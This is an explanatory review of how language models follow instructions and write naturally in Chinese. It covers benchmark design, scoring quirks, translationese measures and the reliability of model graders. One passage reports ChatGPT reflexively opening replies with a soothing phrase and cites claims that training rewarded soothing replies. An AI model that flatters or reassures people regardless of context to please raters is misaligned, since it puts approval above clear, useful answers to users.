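Besides asking for brevity, users may ask for exactly three paragraphs, a particular word in the title, or a layout that another program can read. A model can get the pen problem right in Chinese and still ignore such a request. Researchers have measured how often models comply in Chinese and in English, but most of the tests began as English tests, and some of their instructions don't work in Chinese.

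### How a program checks an instruction

IFEval, a widely used English test from 2023, contains only instructions that a program can check, such as "write exactly three paragraphs." A human or another language model would have to judge whether a response follows an instruction like "be polite." The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes IFEval as 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction, including rules about capital letters and keywords.

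A prompt may contain several instructions, so IFEval has two measures. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions that the model followed. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. A model that follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all the instructions in only 73% of prompts with three instructions (0.9³).

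Each measure has a strict and a loose version. The strict version checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. The loose version also accepts a reply that passes after the program removes formatting marks or trims the beginning or end. Researchers often report the average of the four scores.

### Three English rules in Chinese

Chinese characters have no capital forms, so an instruction to answer in capital letters has no meaning for a Chinese reply. Whether the reply passes depends on how the checking program works. A program that converts the reply to capitals and checks that nothing changed will pass every purely Chinese reply, while one that looks for capital letters will fail them all. *IndicIFEval* (2026), a version of IFEval for 14 Indian languages, puts the rules about capital and small letters in a category called "English".

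A limit of 100 words causes a different problem, because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. Take 小红买了4支笔，付了20元，应找回8元。 (Xiaohong bought four pens and paid 20 yuan, so 8 yuan in change is due.) Its length depends on the method of counting:

| Method | Count |
|---|---|
| Split at spaces | 1 |
| Split at spaces and punctuation | 3 |
| Divide into Chinese words | about 14 |
| Count characters, treating each number as one | 16 |

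If a program counts words by splitting at spaces, almost any Chinese essay satisfies "at most 100 words" and almost none satisfies "at least 100 words". *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) counts characters instead, treating each number as one unit. Chinese speakers usually state limits this way, as in 100字 (100 characters). But 100 characters usually hold less content than 100 English words, so translating a 100-word limit as 100字 makes it stricter.

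A program that checks a ban on commas must look for the Chinese comma (，), which is a different character from the English one. If it looked only for the English comma, it would pass the sentence above, which contains two Chinese commas. *MaXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a test in 23 languages, takes such differences in punctuation into account. Chinese also separates items in a list with 、, where English would use a comma. This mark has its own name in Chinese, so a ban on 逗号 (commas) doesn't cover it, and a program that counts it would fail a response that followed the instruction.

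Translating an instruction-following test can change the questions, as it can with knowledge and reasoning tests, but it can also cause marking errors that raise or lower the Chinese score. Xiao and colleagues avoid some of these errors by labelling each rule as suitable for both languages, for English only or for Chinese only. On their test, which combines text with images, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (2025) scored 79.0% in Chinese and 78.6% in English, but the prompts in the two languages aren't translations of each other, so one set may be easier.

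Two earlier tests, CIF-Bench (2024) and CFBench, were built for Chinese rather than translated. CFBench covers a wide range of real situations, but as Xiao and colleagues point out, it is scored mainly by a language model with a checklist, so its scores also depend on that model. *M-IFEval* (2025) added rules specific to Spanish, French and Japanese, such as how often ñ must appear, but none for Chinese.

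### Marco-Bench-MIF

*Marco-Bench-MIF*, by Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed attempt to adapt IFEval to Chinese, and covers 30 languages. They began with Google Translate, had professional translators correct the results, and used language models to look for remaining errors. They then localised the prompts by adapting them to each culture. For example, a story about Thanksgiving could become one about Diwali for Indian readers. If at least two of three language models rejected a localised prompt, a person reviewed it.

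They also had to make each translated prompt match its checking program. If the original prompt asks for the word "sneaker" ten times, the translation and the program must use the same Chinese word. A model that writes 运动鞋 as instructed will fail if the program checks for 球鞋, another word for sports shoes. They changed the rules about capital letters for Chinese and adjusted the programs to Chinese punctuation.

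For Chinese and four other languages, a machine-translated version was kept for comparison. The table shows the average of the four IFEval scores for some of the 25 models, most of them from 2024.

| Model | English | Chinese, localised | Chinese, machine-translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 83.6% | 80.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.3% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.7% | 81.8% | 80.4% |
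| Aya-Expanse-32B | 74.3% | 75.4% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 74.2% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.6% | 44.8% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.0% | 40.5% | 35.8% |
| Average of all 25 | 76.2% | 65.8% | 64.2% |

The average gap between English and localised Chinese is 10.4 points, but five Llama models account for about two thirds of it. The other 20 models scored 4.3 points lower in Chinese on average, and two of them scored higher. Even the 4.3 points may not be due to Chinese alone, because IFEval had been public since 2023 and developers could have tuned their models on English instructions of this kind.

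Localising the Chinese prompts made little difference, raising average prompt-level accuracy from 53.6% to 55.2% and instruction-level accuracy from 74.9% to 76.3%. At the prompt level, 19 of the 25 models did better on the localised version, but their results aren't independent because they all answered the same prompts. Localisation also changed names and topics, which could have made some tasks easier. Zeng and colleagues state in their summary that machine translation underestimates accuracy by 7–22%. That range doesn't describe their Chinese results, and the 7-point difference they cite is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Yoruba.

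*MaXIFE* reports a similar gap on a separate set of 795 prompts. Its scores include partial credit for replies that nearly comply. Five commercial models from 2024 or earlier averaged 77.0% in Chinese and 79.7% in English. GPT-4o had the largest gap, with 81.9% in Chinese and 86.2% in English, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores differed by only 0.4 points. GPT-4o's gap is probably too large to be chance, but the model also scored more than three points higher in Swedish than in English. GPT-4o is unlikely to understand instructions better in Swedish, so the translations or the checking programs can probably create differences of this size.

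### Replies in the wrong language

*Marco-Bench-MIF* includes an instruction to reply in a named language. Across prompts in all 30 languages, GPT-4o followed it 95.4% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 94.0%, Qwen2.5-72B 91.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 58.3%. For the Chinese prompts, Zeng and colleagues report an average of about 91% across models.

These figures don't show how often a model keeps to Chinese, because a prompt may ask for a different language. One Chinese prompt asks for a joke in Swahili containing the words for "Thursday" and "merge", and allows no other language. GPT-4o told the joke in Chinese. The prompt gives the two words in Chinese, so a model that took it literally could not include them and still write only in Swahili.

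*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tests the answer language more directly. Its Language Confusion Benchmark includes Chinese prompts, where the user would expect a Chinese reply, and English prompts that explicitly ask for one. A detector checks the language of each line, and the line-level pass rate is the share of replies in which every line is in the right language.

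| Model (all 2024) | Chinese prompt | English prompt asking for Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.0% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Mistral Large | 66.0% | 46.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.0% | 4.3% |

Every model in the table did worse when the prompt was in English. The English prompts included longer and more complex tasks, which may account for part of the difference. The replies were also no more than 100 tokens long, so the models had little chance to switch to another language later in a reply.

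The benchmark's second measure, the word-level pass rate, is the share of Chinese replies that contain no stray English words. Capitalised words do not count as stray, since names and abbreviations such as AI are normal in Chinese text. The measure excludes replies that failed the line-level check, so a model that answers in English 99 times out of 100 could score 100% if its single Chinese reply contains no stray English. The two rates therefore need to be read together.

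A tendency to answer in English probably explains much of Llama 3's low score on *Marco-Bench-MIF*, since an English reply will usually lack the required Chinese keywords. This explanation is less convincing for Llama 3.1 70B, which answered 99% of the Chinese prompts in Chinese on Marchisio and colleagues' benchmark but scored only 44.8% on *Marco-Bench-MIF*. The extra instructions may have made it switch back to English, or it may have answered in Chinese but broken the other rules. Scoring only its Chinese replies would distinguish these possibilities.

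Naming the answer language in the prompt can greatly reduce the number of answers in the wrong language. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng, June 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on summarising up to 1,000 Chinese news articles. The share of summaries in the wrong language was 98.9% when the prompt didn't name the answer language and 9.1% when it did. The researchers then added a fixed bonus to the model's score for every Chinese token, which makes English less likely without blocking it, and the share fell to zero. The summaries also overlapped slightly more with the reference summaries than before.

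In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the Language Confusion Benchmark on six small models, with four worked examples in each prompt, and varied the language of the examples. The language combinations that caused trouble depended on the model much more than in their classification tasks.

*TLPO* (2026) also reports a "word pass rate", but its figures aren't comparable to the original ones because it defines the term as the share of words in the right language. A 100-word Chinese reply with one English word scores 99% by that definition but fails by Marchisio and colleagues' definition.

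Newer commercial models rarely make this mistake. Zhang and colleagues, whose language filter was discussed earlier, tested several 2025 models on translation into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. Stray Chinese or Japanese characters appeared in 0.57% of GPT-5-Chat's replies, 2.27% of Qwen3-235B-Instruct's and none of Claude Sonnet 4's. These rates measure how often Chinese appears in output meant to be in other languages. English could appear in Chinese output at different rates.

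### One system prompt in four languages

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, tested whether translating a system prompt changes how models follow it. Mason used Gemini Flash 2.0 to translate a prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into Mandarin Chinese, French and Spanish, then tested 22 of its instructions with one user message each. The user messages were always in English.

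| Model | English | Mandarin | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.736 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 (2025) | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek V3 (2025 version) | 0.799 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (2025) | 0.726 | 0.819 | 0.753 | 0.788 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means full compliance. Averaged over the four models, the score was 0.790 in English and 0.788 in Mandarin. Judging by these averages alone, the language made almost no difference.

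Scores on individual instructions, however, sometimes differed sharply between English and Mandarin. Mistral scored 0.00 in English and 1.00 in Mandarin on an instruction not to add makeshift code just to keep old versions of a program working. Haiku scored 1.00 in English and 0.00 in Mandarin on an instruction not to use its to-do list tool while saving changes to a project. Mason reports the opposite pattern for Gemini on the to-do list instruction, but also reports elsewhere that Gemini scored 0.00 on it in every language, so the Gemini result is unreliable.

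Each of these reversals involves a single user message, which Mason ran three times with the randomness turned off. With only 22 instructions, one complete reversal moves a model's average by 0.045, so Haiku's 0.070 deficit in Mandarin equals about one and a half such reversals. For some instructions, the tested model also graded its own replies.

The translation itself caused at least one apparent language effect. Haiku's score on an instruction to prefer a certain tool when searching code rose from 0.50 in English to 1.00 in Mandarin. Gemini's translation had put the word for "prefer" in bold, while the English prompt had it in plain type. Mason thinks the bold type resolved an ambiguity in the original. Testing English with the bold type and Mandarin without it would show how much of the gain came from the emphasis. No native speaker checked the translations, so there may be other changes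 of this kind.

Length is another possible confound, because the Mandarin prompt had 43% as many characters as the English one. Mason padded the Mandarin prompt with neutral text to the same number of characters. This changed scores in both directions, raising Gemini's on one instruction from 0.0 to 1.0 and lowering Haiku's on another from 1.0 to 0.28.

Rewording helped in one case. Mason replaced the instruction about the to-do list tool with a plain list of what was disabled and what was required, and Haiku's Mandarin score rose from 0.00 to 1.00. Across the four models, the variance between languages fell by 81%. Mason compared this with the change in 21 instructions that hadn't been reworded and obtained p = 0.045 (1/22), the lowest value possible with 21 comparisons. Mason argues that commands carry different social force in different languages, while statements of fact carry over more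 easily. But the new version was also a clearer list, so the layout could have caused the improvement.

### Chinese instructions for the same task

*IFMTBench*, by Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), isolates the language of the instructions better than the other tests. Each task is to translate a text while obeying constraints, such as using the terms in a glossary or preserving the structure of a data file. The instructions exist in seven languages, while the source and target languages stay the same, so a Chinese instruction and an English one can ask for the same translation from Japanese into German.

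For strict requirements such as glossary terms, a reply gets 1 or 0. For style and use of context, a language model gives a mark between 0 and 1. The final score multiplies the two parts:

$$\text{score} = (\text{product of the strict marks}) \times (\text{average of the graded marks})$$

A translation that uses all the required terms and gets 0.8 for style scores 0.8, but one that misses a required term scores 0 regardless of style. The table shows results for tasks with one constraint, grouped by the language of the instruction.

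| Model | Chinese | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (2026) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B (2026) | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Average of 14 models | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The language of the instructions affected scores by an average of 0.054 between a model's best and worst languages, and the smallest models varied most. But models did equally well in Chinese and English, both in this comparison and on tasks with several constraints, where each language averaged 0.63. Nine of the 14 models come from Chinese companies, which might favour Chinese, but Google's four Gemma models also did no worse in Chinese.

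These results make it unlikely that current models generally follow Chinese instructions less well. A general weakness should also have lowered most models' scores by similar amounts in the other tests, but the gap on *Marco-Bench-MIF* ranged from a slight advantage for Chinese to a loss of more than 40 points, and in Mason's experiment the same model could gain on one instruction and lose on another. It is much more likely that performance depends on the particular combination of model, language and wording.

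*IFMTBench* varies the language of the instructions but not of the reply, so it does not rule out a small weakness in following instructions when writing in Chinese. *Marco-Bench-MIF* and *MaXIFE* usually require a Chinese reply as well, but their gaps of about three to four points could come from writing in Chinese, from the translated prompts or from the checking programs. A test with instructions first written in Chinese and then translated into English would help to separate these causes. If the gap came mainly from translation, it should shrink or even reverse in such a test.

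## How clearly models write in Chinese

A correct reply that is entirely in Chinese and follows every instruction can still irritate the reader. In 2026, Chinese users of ChatGPT began to mock a sentence it kept using, 我会稳稳地接住你 ("I will catch you steadily"). Some drew ChatGPT as a giant airbag ready to break someone's fall. *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese*, by Wilkins, summarises a report on this that Wired published in May.

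*网络流行语稳稳地接住你是什么梗？* (2026), an explainer of the meme on the Chinese news portal 中华网, gives a longer version, 不躲，不藏，不绕，不逃，稳稳地接住你 ("not dodging, not hiding, not going round it, not running away, catching you steadily"). ChatGPT reportedly opened with such lines even when users asked mathematics questions or corrected its mistakes. If it opened its answer to the pen problem this way, 应找回8元 ("8 yuan change is due") would still be correct, but a pupil would have to read a promise of emotional support first.

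The phrase itself is normal Chinese. Counsellors and novelists use it for accepting someone's distress. Users object to meeting it everywhere.

### Where the phrase may come from

One explanation is that the model translates an English phrase too literally. "I've got you" can mean "I understand", "I'll help" or "I've caught you", and 中华网 suggests that the model translated the last sense and then embellished it. It offers only the resemblance between the English and Chinese phrases as evidence. A simple first test would be to count how often ChatGPT writes "I've got you" when asked the same questions in English.

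The other explanation is training. 中华网 says that training gave soothing replies high scores, so the model learned to soothe everyone, but it cites no source. Wilkins reports that, according to Wired, the people who rate replies during training tend to prefer familiar phrases, which the model then overuses. Max Spero, whose company Pangram makes software for detecting AI writing, told Wired that developers don't know how to teach a model that a good phrase is no longer good the tenth time it appears. Wired's explanation fits the use of the phrase in replies to mathematics questions, where users don't need soothing, but it isn't a measurement either.

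Both explanations could be right, since carry-over from English would explain the wording of these phrases and training would explain why models use them so often. But English can't be the source of every such habit, because Wired also found ChatGPT using 砍一刀 ("help me cut the price"), an advertising slogan of the Chinese shopping platform Pinduoduo.

Carry-over is easier to recognise in complaints from programmers. *晕…这年头还有说人话的AI不* (Jay, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, collects baffling phrases from the progress reports of coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Fable. One is 单腿哑火, roughly "single leg misfires". It probably comes from the English "one leg is dead", as English-speaking programmers may call one of two parallel or backup paths a leg. A Chinese reader who knows every character still can't tell what has failed.

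Jay also blames heavy training on coding and the clipped style that some companies have given their models' reasoning to save tokens. Jay writes that Claude Opus 5.5 had largely dropped the jargon by October 2026 and that Google's Gemini was the easiest to read, partly because of its layout. These are one writer's impressions, supported by screenshots.

### Translators mark the unnatural parts

To measure how often models translate too literally, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Literalism*, had them translate 200 English documents into Chinese, 50 each from CNN, Wikipedia, scientific papers and the question site Quora. Three professional translators marked every passage that followed the English too closely in its phrasing or sentence structure. They marked about twice as many problems with sentence structure as with phrasing.

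The researchers then calculated the share of each translation's length that the translators had marked and averaged the three results. They counted a translation as having significant translationese if the share was above 20%. The table gives the percentage of translations above that threshold. All the models date from 2023 or 2024, and a dash means the researchers didn't test that combination.

| Model | Plain request | Request with style requirements | Translate, then revise |
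|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 43% | 35% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 55% | 44% |
| ALMA-13B (translation model) | 36% | – | – |
| ALMA-7B (translation model) | 39% | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | – | – |

Telling the model what style to aim for improved GPT-4's result by 8 points, but GPT-3.5 did 3 points worse, a difference of only six documents. Having each model revise its own translation, with the same style requirements, helped both. For GPT-4, revision removed significant translationese from a net 36 of the 200 documents, far more than chance would explain.

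GPT-4 could evidently write more natural Chinese than it did at first. Li and colleagues trace the problem to the examples models learn to translate from. In a sample of English–Chinese pairs from a widely used training set, 40.4% of the translations were above the same 20% threshold. GPT-4 then revised the training translations, and a small Llama model learned from the revised versions. The translators gave its output an average rank of 1.4 out of three, where 1 is best, compared with 2.3 for a model trained on the original translations and 2.2 for one trained on new GPT-4 translations.

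### Perplexity as a cheaper measure

Professional translators are slow and expensive, so researchers often use perplexity instead. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the $i$-th of $N$ tokens the probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

If every token in a text had a probability of 1 in 100, the text would have a perplexity of 100. Unnatural wording should be harder to predict and so have a higher perplexity.

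In an example from Li and colleagues, a model translated "cats suffer night blindness" as 猫将遭受夜盲症, which has a perplexity of 335.3. Chinese speakers use 遭受 for suffering a loss or a disaster, and 患上 for getting an illness. The revision, 猫会患上夜盲症, has a perplexity of 154.1. It also replaces 将 with 会, a more conversational way to mark the future, so the change of verb may not account for the whole drop.

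In another example, the English sentence ends with "in the task", and the model put 在任务中 at the end of the Chinese sentence too, where it doesn't belong. Moving it to the front lowered the perplexity from 151.5 to 128.8. The revised sentence flows better, but both versions translate "fine-tuned", a technical term for further training, as 细化训练 instead of the standard 微调, which would puzzle a specialist.

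Across the English–Chinese translations, perplexity had a correlation of 0.34 with the share of text that the translators marked, so it accounts for only about 12% of the variation in their judgements (0.34²). Perplexity also depends heavily on the kind of text. One of the trained models averaged a perplexity of 13.8 on whole documents and 103.3 on single sentences from another test, so comparing scores is of little use unless the texts are of similar length and type.

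A low perplexity may also just mean that a text resembles what a language model would write. A model would easily predict a stock phrase that it has learned to overuse. Perplexity would probably not reveal the problem with 稳稳地接住你, a natural phrase used in the wrong place.

### An English accent in original writing

In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) tested whether English patterns appear in models' Chinese even when the models aren't translating from English. They had six small open models write descriptions of 3,722 Wikipedia topics in Chinese, English and French, then compared the results with Wikipedia's own text.

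A single passive sentence looks normal, and a reader would notice that passives are overused only after reading hundreds of texts. The researchers therefore compared whole collections of text, using one measure for vocabulary and another for sentence structure. They tried to check these measures against human judgements, but the annotators found it hard to tell whether an individual text sounded natural.

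The vocabulary measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let $P$ be the share of each word in the human text, $Q$ its share in the model's text, and $M$ the average of the two. Then

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

In an invented example, people writing about illness choose 患上 90% of the time and 遭受 10%, while a model chooses each half the time. The averages in $M$ are 70% and 30%, and the divergence, using base-2 logarithms, is about 0.15, or 15%. It would be zero if the model used the words in the same proportions as people do, and 100% if the model and people had no words in common.

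To compare sentence structure, a program turns each sentence into a tree that links every word to the word it depends on and labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Another program scores how similar two trees are by counting the small patterns they share. The divergence is the average similarity between pairs of human sentences, plus the average between pairs of model sentences, minus twice the average between a human sentence and a model sentence. It is zero if human and model sentences are, on average, as similar to each other as sentences from the same source are.

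Lower values in the table mean more natural writing. The first row compares one set of human texts with another.

| Writer | English vocabulary | Chinese vocabulary | Chinese sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23.1 | 25.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.8 | 33.3 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 25.1 | 34.8 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.0 | 36.9 | 15.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 23.3 | 39.0 | 17.3 |
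| Qwen2-7B | 25.3 | 37.1 | 20.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 30.4 | 41.0 | 23.3 |

In Chinese, the best model's vocabulary was a little over 7 points from the human value, as far as the worst model's in English. The two Qwen models, though made in China, had the least natural sentence structure. Guo and colleagues suspect the cause is text written by other models in Qwen's training data, but they didn't have the data to check.

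The models' English also differed from human English, so a large divergence doesn't necessarily come from English. Counts of particular patterns are more direct evidence. The next table shows how often three such patterns occurred per 40,000 word sequences.

| Pattern | Example | Human English | Human Chinese | Llama-3.1's Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two adjectives joined by "and" | 真诚和直接 ("sincere and direct") | 37 | 4 | 22 |
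| Pronoun with a passive verb | 他被释放 ("he was released") | 175 | 10 | 56 |
| Preposition, "this" or similar, noun, preposition | 在此次比赛中 ("in this match") | 300 | 3 | 22 |

Llama-3.1 used all three patterns far more often than Chinese writers did. Guo and colleagues conclude from a chart that the model's sentence structures are closer to human English than to human Chinese. These counts support a weaker claim, because for two of the three patterns the model's figure is much closer to the Chinese one than to the English one. They also picked the patterns to illustrate English influence, so other patterns may show less of it.

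All the models wrote more natural Chinese when the instructions were in Chinese than when they were asked in English to write in Chinese. A user who wants readable Chinese therefore has a reason to ask in Chinese, whatever the effect on accuracy.

### Accuracy and naturalness can come apart

Qwen2-7B answered 80.1% of the questions correctly on CMMLU, a Chinese test of general knowledge, while Llama-3.1-8B answered 55.4% correctly. But Llama wrote more natural Chinese in the Wikipedia descriptions and in school-style essays. The two models' answers to open questions were about equally natural.

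Guo and colleagues also trained both models to prefer answers by Chinese writers over the same answers translated into English and back. On open questions, the divergence in Llama's sentence structure fell from 12.2 to 9.4, its vocabulary hardly changed, and its CMMLU score stayed at about 55%. Before this training, the model ended an essay's account of a contest with 胜利者被宣布出来, a word-for-word version of "the winner was announced". Afterward, it wrote that the fastest contestant had won the championship. Models can apparently write more natural Chinese without becoming less accurate, at least on multiple-choice questions.

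These were small models from 2024, all much weaker than current ones. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence, though not for Chinese, in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*. They trained a program to distinguish original European Parliament speeches from translated ones, then applied it to speeches written by Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) and Llama 3.3 70B (2024). It classified 60.2% of Gemini's German texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translated, although both models had written directly in German.

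A native speaker who read a sample of single sentences flagged none of Gemini's. Valentini and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences removes the odd words that readers notice, but not small shifts in how often a model uses common ones. For instance, German speeches by native speakers contain more uses of *auch* ("also"). However, the comparison between the program and the reader is weak. The program judged passages of about 2,000 tokens, which give far more evidence than a sentence, and the reader probably saw only about eight sentences from each model, based on the reported percentages. If 30% of Gemini's sentences had sounded translated, a sample of eight would contain none about 6% of the time.

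### How people and models grade clarity

None of these measures shows whether a reader can follow an argument. To test this, researchers usually give a grader the question, the answer and a rubric that describes what each mark means. The grader marks one answer at a time or picks the better of two. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) has a seven-point rubric for naturalness. A text gets 4 if it reads adequately but without full native fluency, and 7 if nobody could distinguish it from original writing.

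People disagree about how well a text reads, even with a rubric. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two people gave the same fluency mark to 66 of 100 non-Chinese texts. Their kappa was 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched the human consensus on 73% of fluency marks and 99% of judgements about whether a text was positive or negative. A grader that is reliable for facts or sentiment may therefore be much less reliable for style.

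*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which two model graders, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3.5, agreed moderately with experts on the coherence of English summaries, but their agreement on fluency was worse than chance. The rubric may have caused this. It required the graders to look for formatting problems, and every summary was in lower case, so the graders may have marked down the missing capitals while the experts ignored them.

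The most detailed check for Chinese is *EssayBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which seven models wrote essays on 80 Chinese topics. Fourteen annotators with a background in Chinese linguistics compared the essays in pairs. Three annotators judged each pair, and agreement between annotators had a kappa of 0.47. Three model graders then scored the essays using detailed questions for each type of essay.

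| Model grader | Rank correlation with people, all essays | Rank correlation, explanatory essays | Separating good from medium essays | Separating good from poor essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The last two columns appear to give the chance that the better essay gets the higher score, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. All three graders could recognise a poor essay, but two struggled to tell a good one from a medium one, which is the distinction needed to compare strong current models. The scores also cover the whole essay, including its ideas and structure, so they don't show whether the graders can detect translationese.

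*Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports agreement of 0.8 to 0.9 between a model grader and experts on translations of Chinese internet slang, but it names accuracy of meaning, not clarity, as the quality graded.

Model graders may even prefer translationese. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) found that they tended to favour machine-translated text over human writing, especially in languages with little training data, so the bias may be smaller in Chinese. The paper linked the bias to the graders' preference for text to which they gave a high probability. A model grader and a perplexity score could therefore be wrong in the same way, and agreement between them would not confirm that a text reads well.

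*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) documents that some researchers never compare their model grader's judgments with people's. Others rely on a model but warn readers about it. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026), a model approved all 119 Chinese test questions that had been rewritten in a separate step to sound more natural, and the paper cautions that this does not replace human checking.

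### The same solution in two languages

No study seems to have had people or models grade the clarity of the same solutions in English and Chinese. In a similar comparison, GPT-4o chose between R1's English and Chinese reasoning traces, but it received the Chinese ones only in English translation.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave model graders the same answers in several languages. The five datasets cover 25 languages in total, and each includes Chinese. The rubric covered correctness and helpfulness, and every answer was the reference answer, so a perfect grader would have accepted them all. On the school mathematics problems of MGSM, GPT-4o accepted 85%. Its kappa across languages was 0.24, and the average kappa over all models and tasks was about 0.3.

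Those values make the graders sound more erratic than they were, because kappa is often low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If a grader accepts a share $p$ of the answers, its verdicts on one answer in two languages differ with a probability of

$$(1-\kappa) \times 2p(1-p)$$

For GPT-4o on MGSM, the estimated share of verdicts that differ between languages is 0.76 × 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about 19%. For GPT-3.5 on a reading test, kappa was only 0.14, but the verdicts differed just 4% of the time. A grader whose verdict changes with the language for one correct mathematics answer in five could easily create a false difference in clarity. The figures pool many languages, so the rate for English and Chinese alone could be lower.

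Comparing ratings directly across languages is also difficult, because a 5 from an English reader and a 4 from a Chinese reader may reflect different standards. An experimenter could instead mix the model's solutions with textbook solutions by native writers in each language, and measure how far below the textbook solutions readers rate the model's. Readers would need to see many solutions from each source, since a phrase like 稳稳地接住你 may be harmless when it appears only once. The experimenter could also plant a mistake in some of the solutions and record how often, and how quickly, pupils find it. This would test whether the working is clear enough to check, and the result wouldn't depend on opinions about style.

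## Reasoning tests written in Chinese

Most of the experiments described so far compared English with Chinese using tests first written in English, such as MGSM and MATH500. A native Chinese benchmark uses questions originally written in Chinese, so it can cover subjects that an English test leaves out, such as Chinese law, idioms and local food. But it usually has no English version to compare against, so a low score may mean that a model is weak in Chinese, doesn't know the subject or reasons badly.

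### Tests made from examinations

*C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) contains 13,948 questions in 52 subjects, mostly from mock exams. The questions range from middle-school history to the qualifying exams for accountants and physicians. *CMMLU* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,528 questions in 67 subjects, including everyday topics such as driving rules and food culture. In both tests, each question has four options and one correct answer.

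In one C-Eval question, a strong acid of pH 2 and a strong alkali of pH 13 mix to give a solution of pH 11, and the model has to find the ratio of acid to alkali by volume. Each litre of alkali supplies 0.1 mol of hydroxide, each litre of acid neutralises 0.01 mol, and each litre of the mixture has 0.001 mol of hydroxide left. With $x$ litres of acid and $y$ of alkali, $0.1y - 0.01x = 0.001(x + y)$, so the ratio is 9:1. In a CMMLU biology question, insects spread a virus between rice plants, and the virus spreads less when there are more frogs in the field. The correct option is that the frogs prey on the insects.

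The table shows some of the first scores. The models saw up to five solved examples before each CMMLU question and none before each C-Eval question.

| Model | C-Eval, 2023 | CMMLU, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.4% | 71.0% |
| Baichuan2-13B | – | 61.9% |
| ChatGPT | 51.0% | 55.5% |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.7% | 39.8% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 38.9% | 37.5% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |

These scores are now only of historical interest. In November 2026, the highest score among the 19 models on LLM Reference's *C-Eval* page was 92.8%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from January 2025. Current models would probably score at least as high, which leaves little room for their scores to differ. Errors in the answer key reduce that room further. Li and colleagues estimated that about 2% of CMMLU's questions had a wrong answer marked as correct or no correct option.

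Both tests require only a letter as the answer. For open models, Li and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next token and took the highest. A model tested this way reads Chinese but doesn't write any reasoning or answer in it. *C-MMLU*, from the documentation for the testing tool EvalScope, describes a different procedure, in which a Chinese prompt asks for step-by-step working before the letter. Two CMMLU scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same procedure.

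INCLUDE, a test built from local examinations in 44 languages, has 545 questions in Chinese, which are also multiple choice. At a score of 60%, the standard error is about 2.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the 12,342 questions in C-Eval's main test set.

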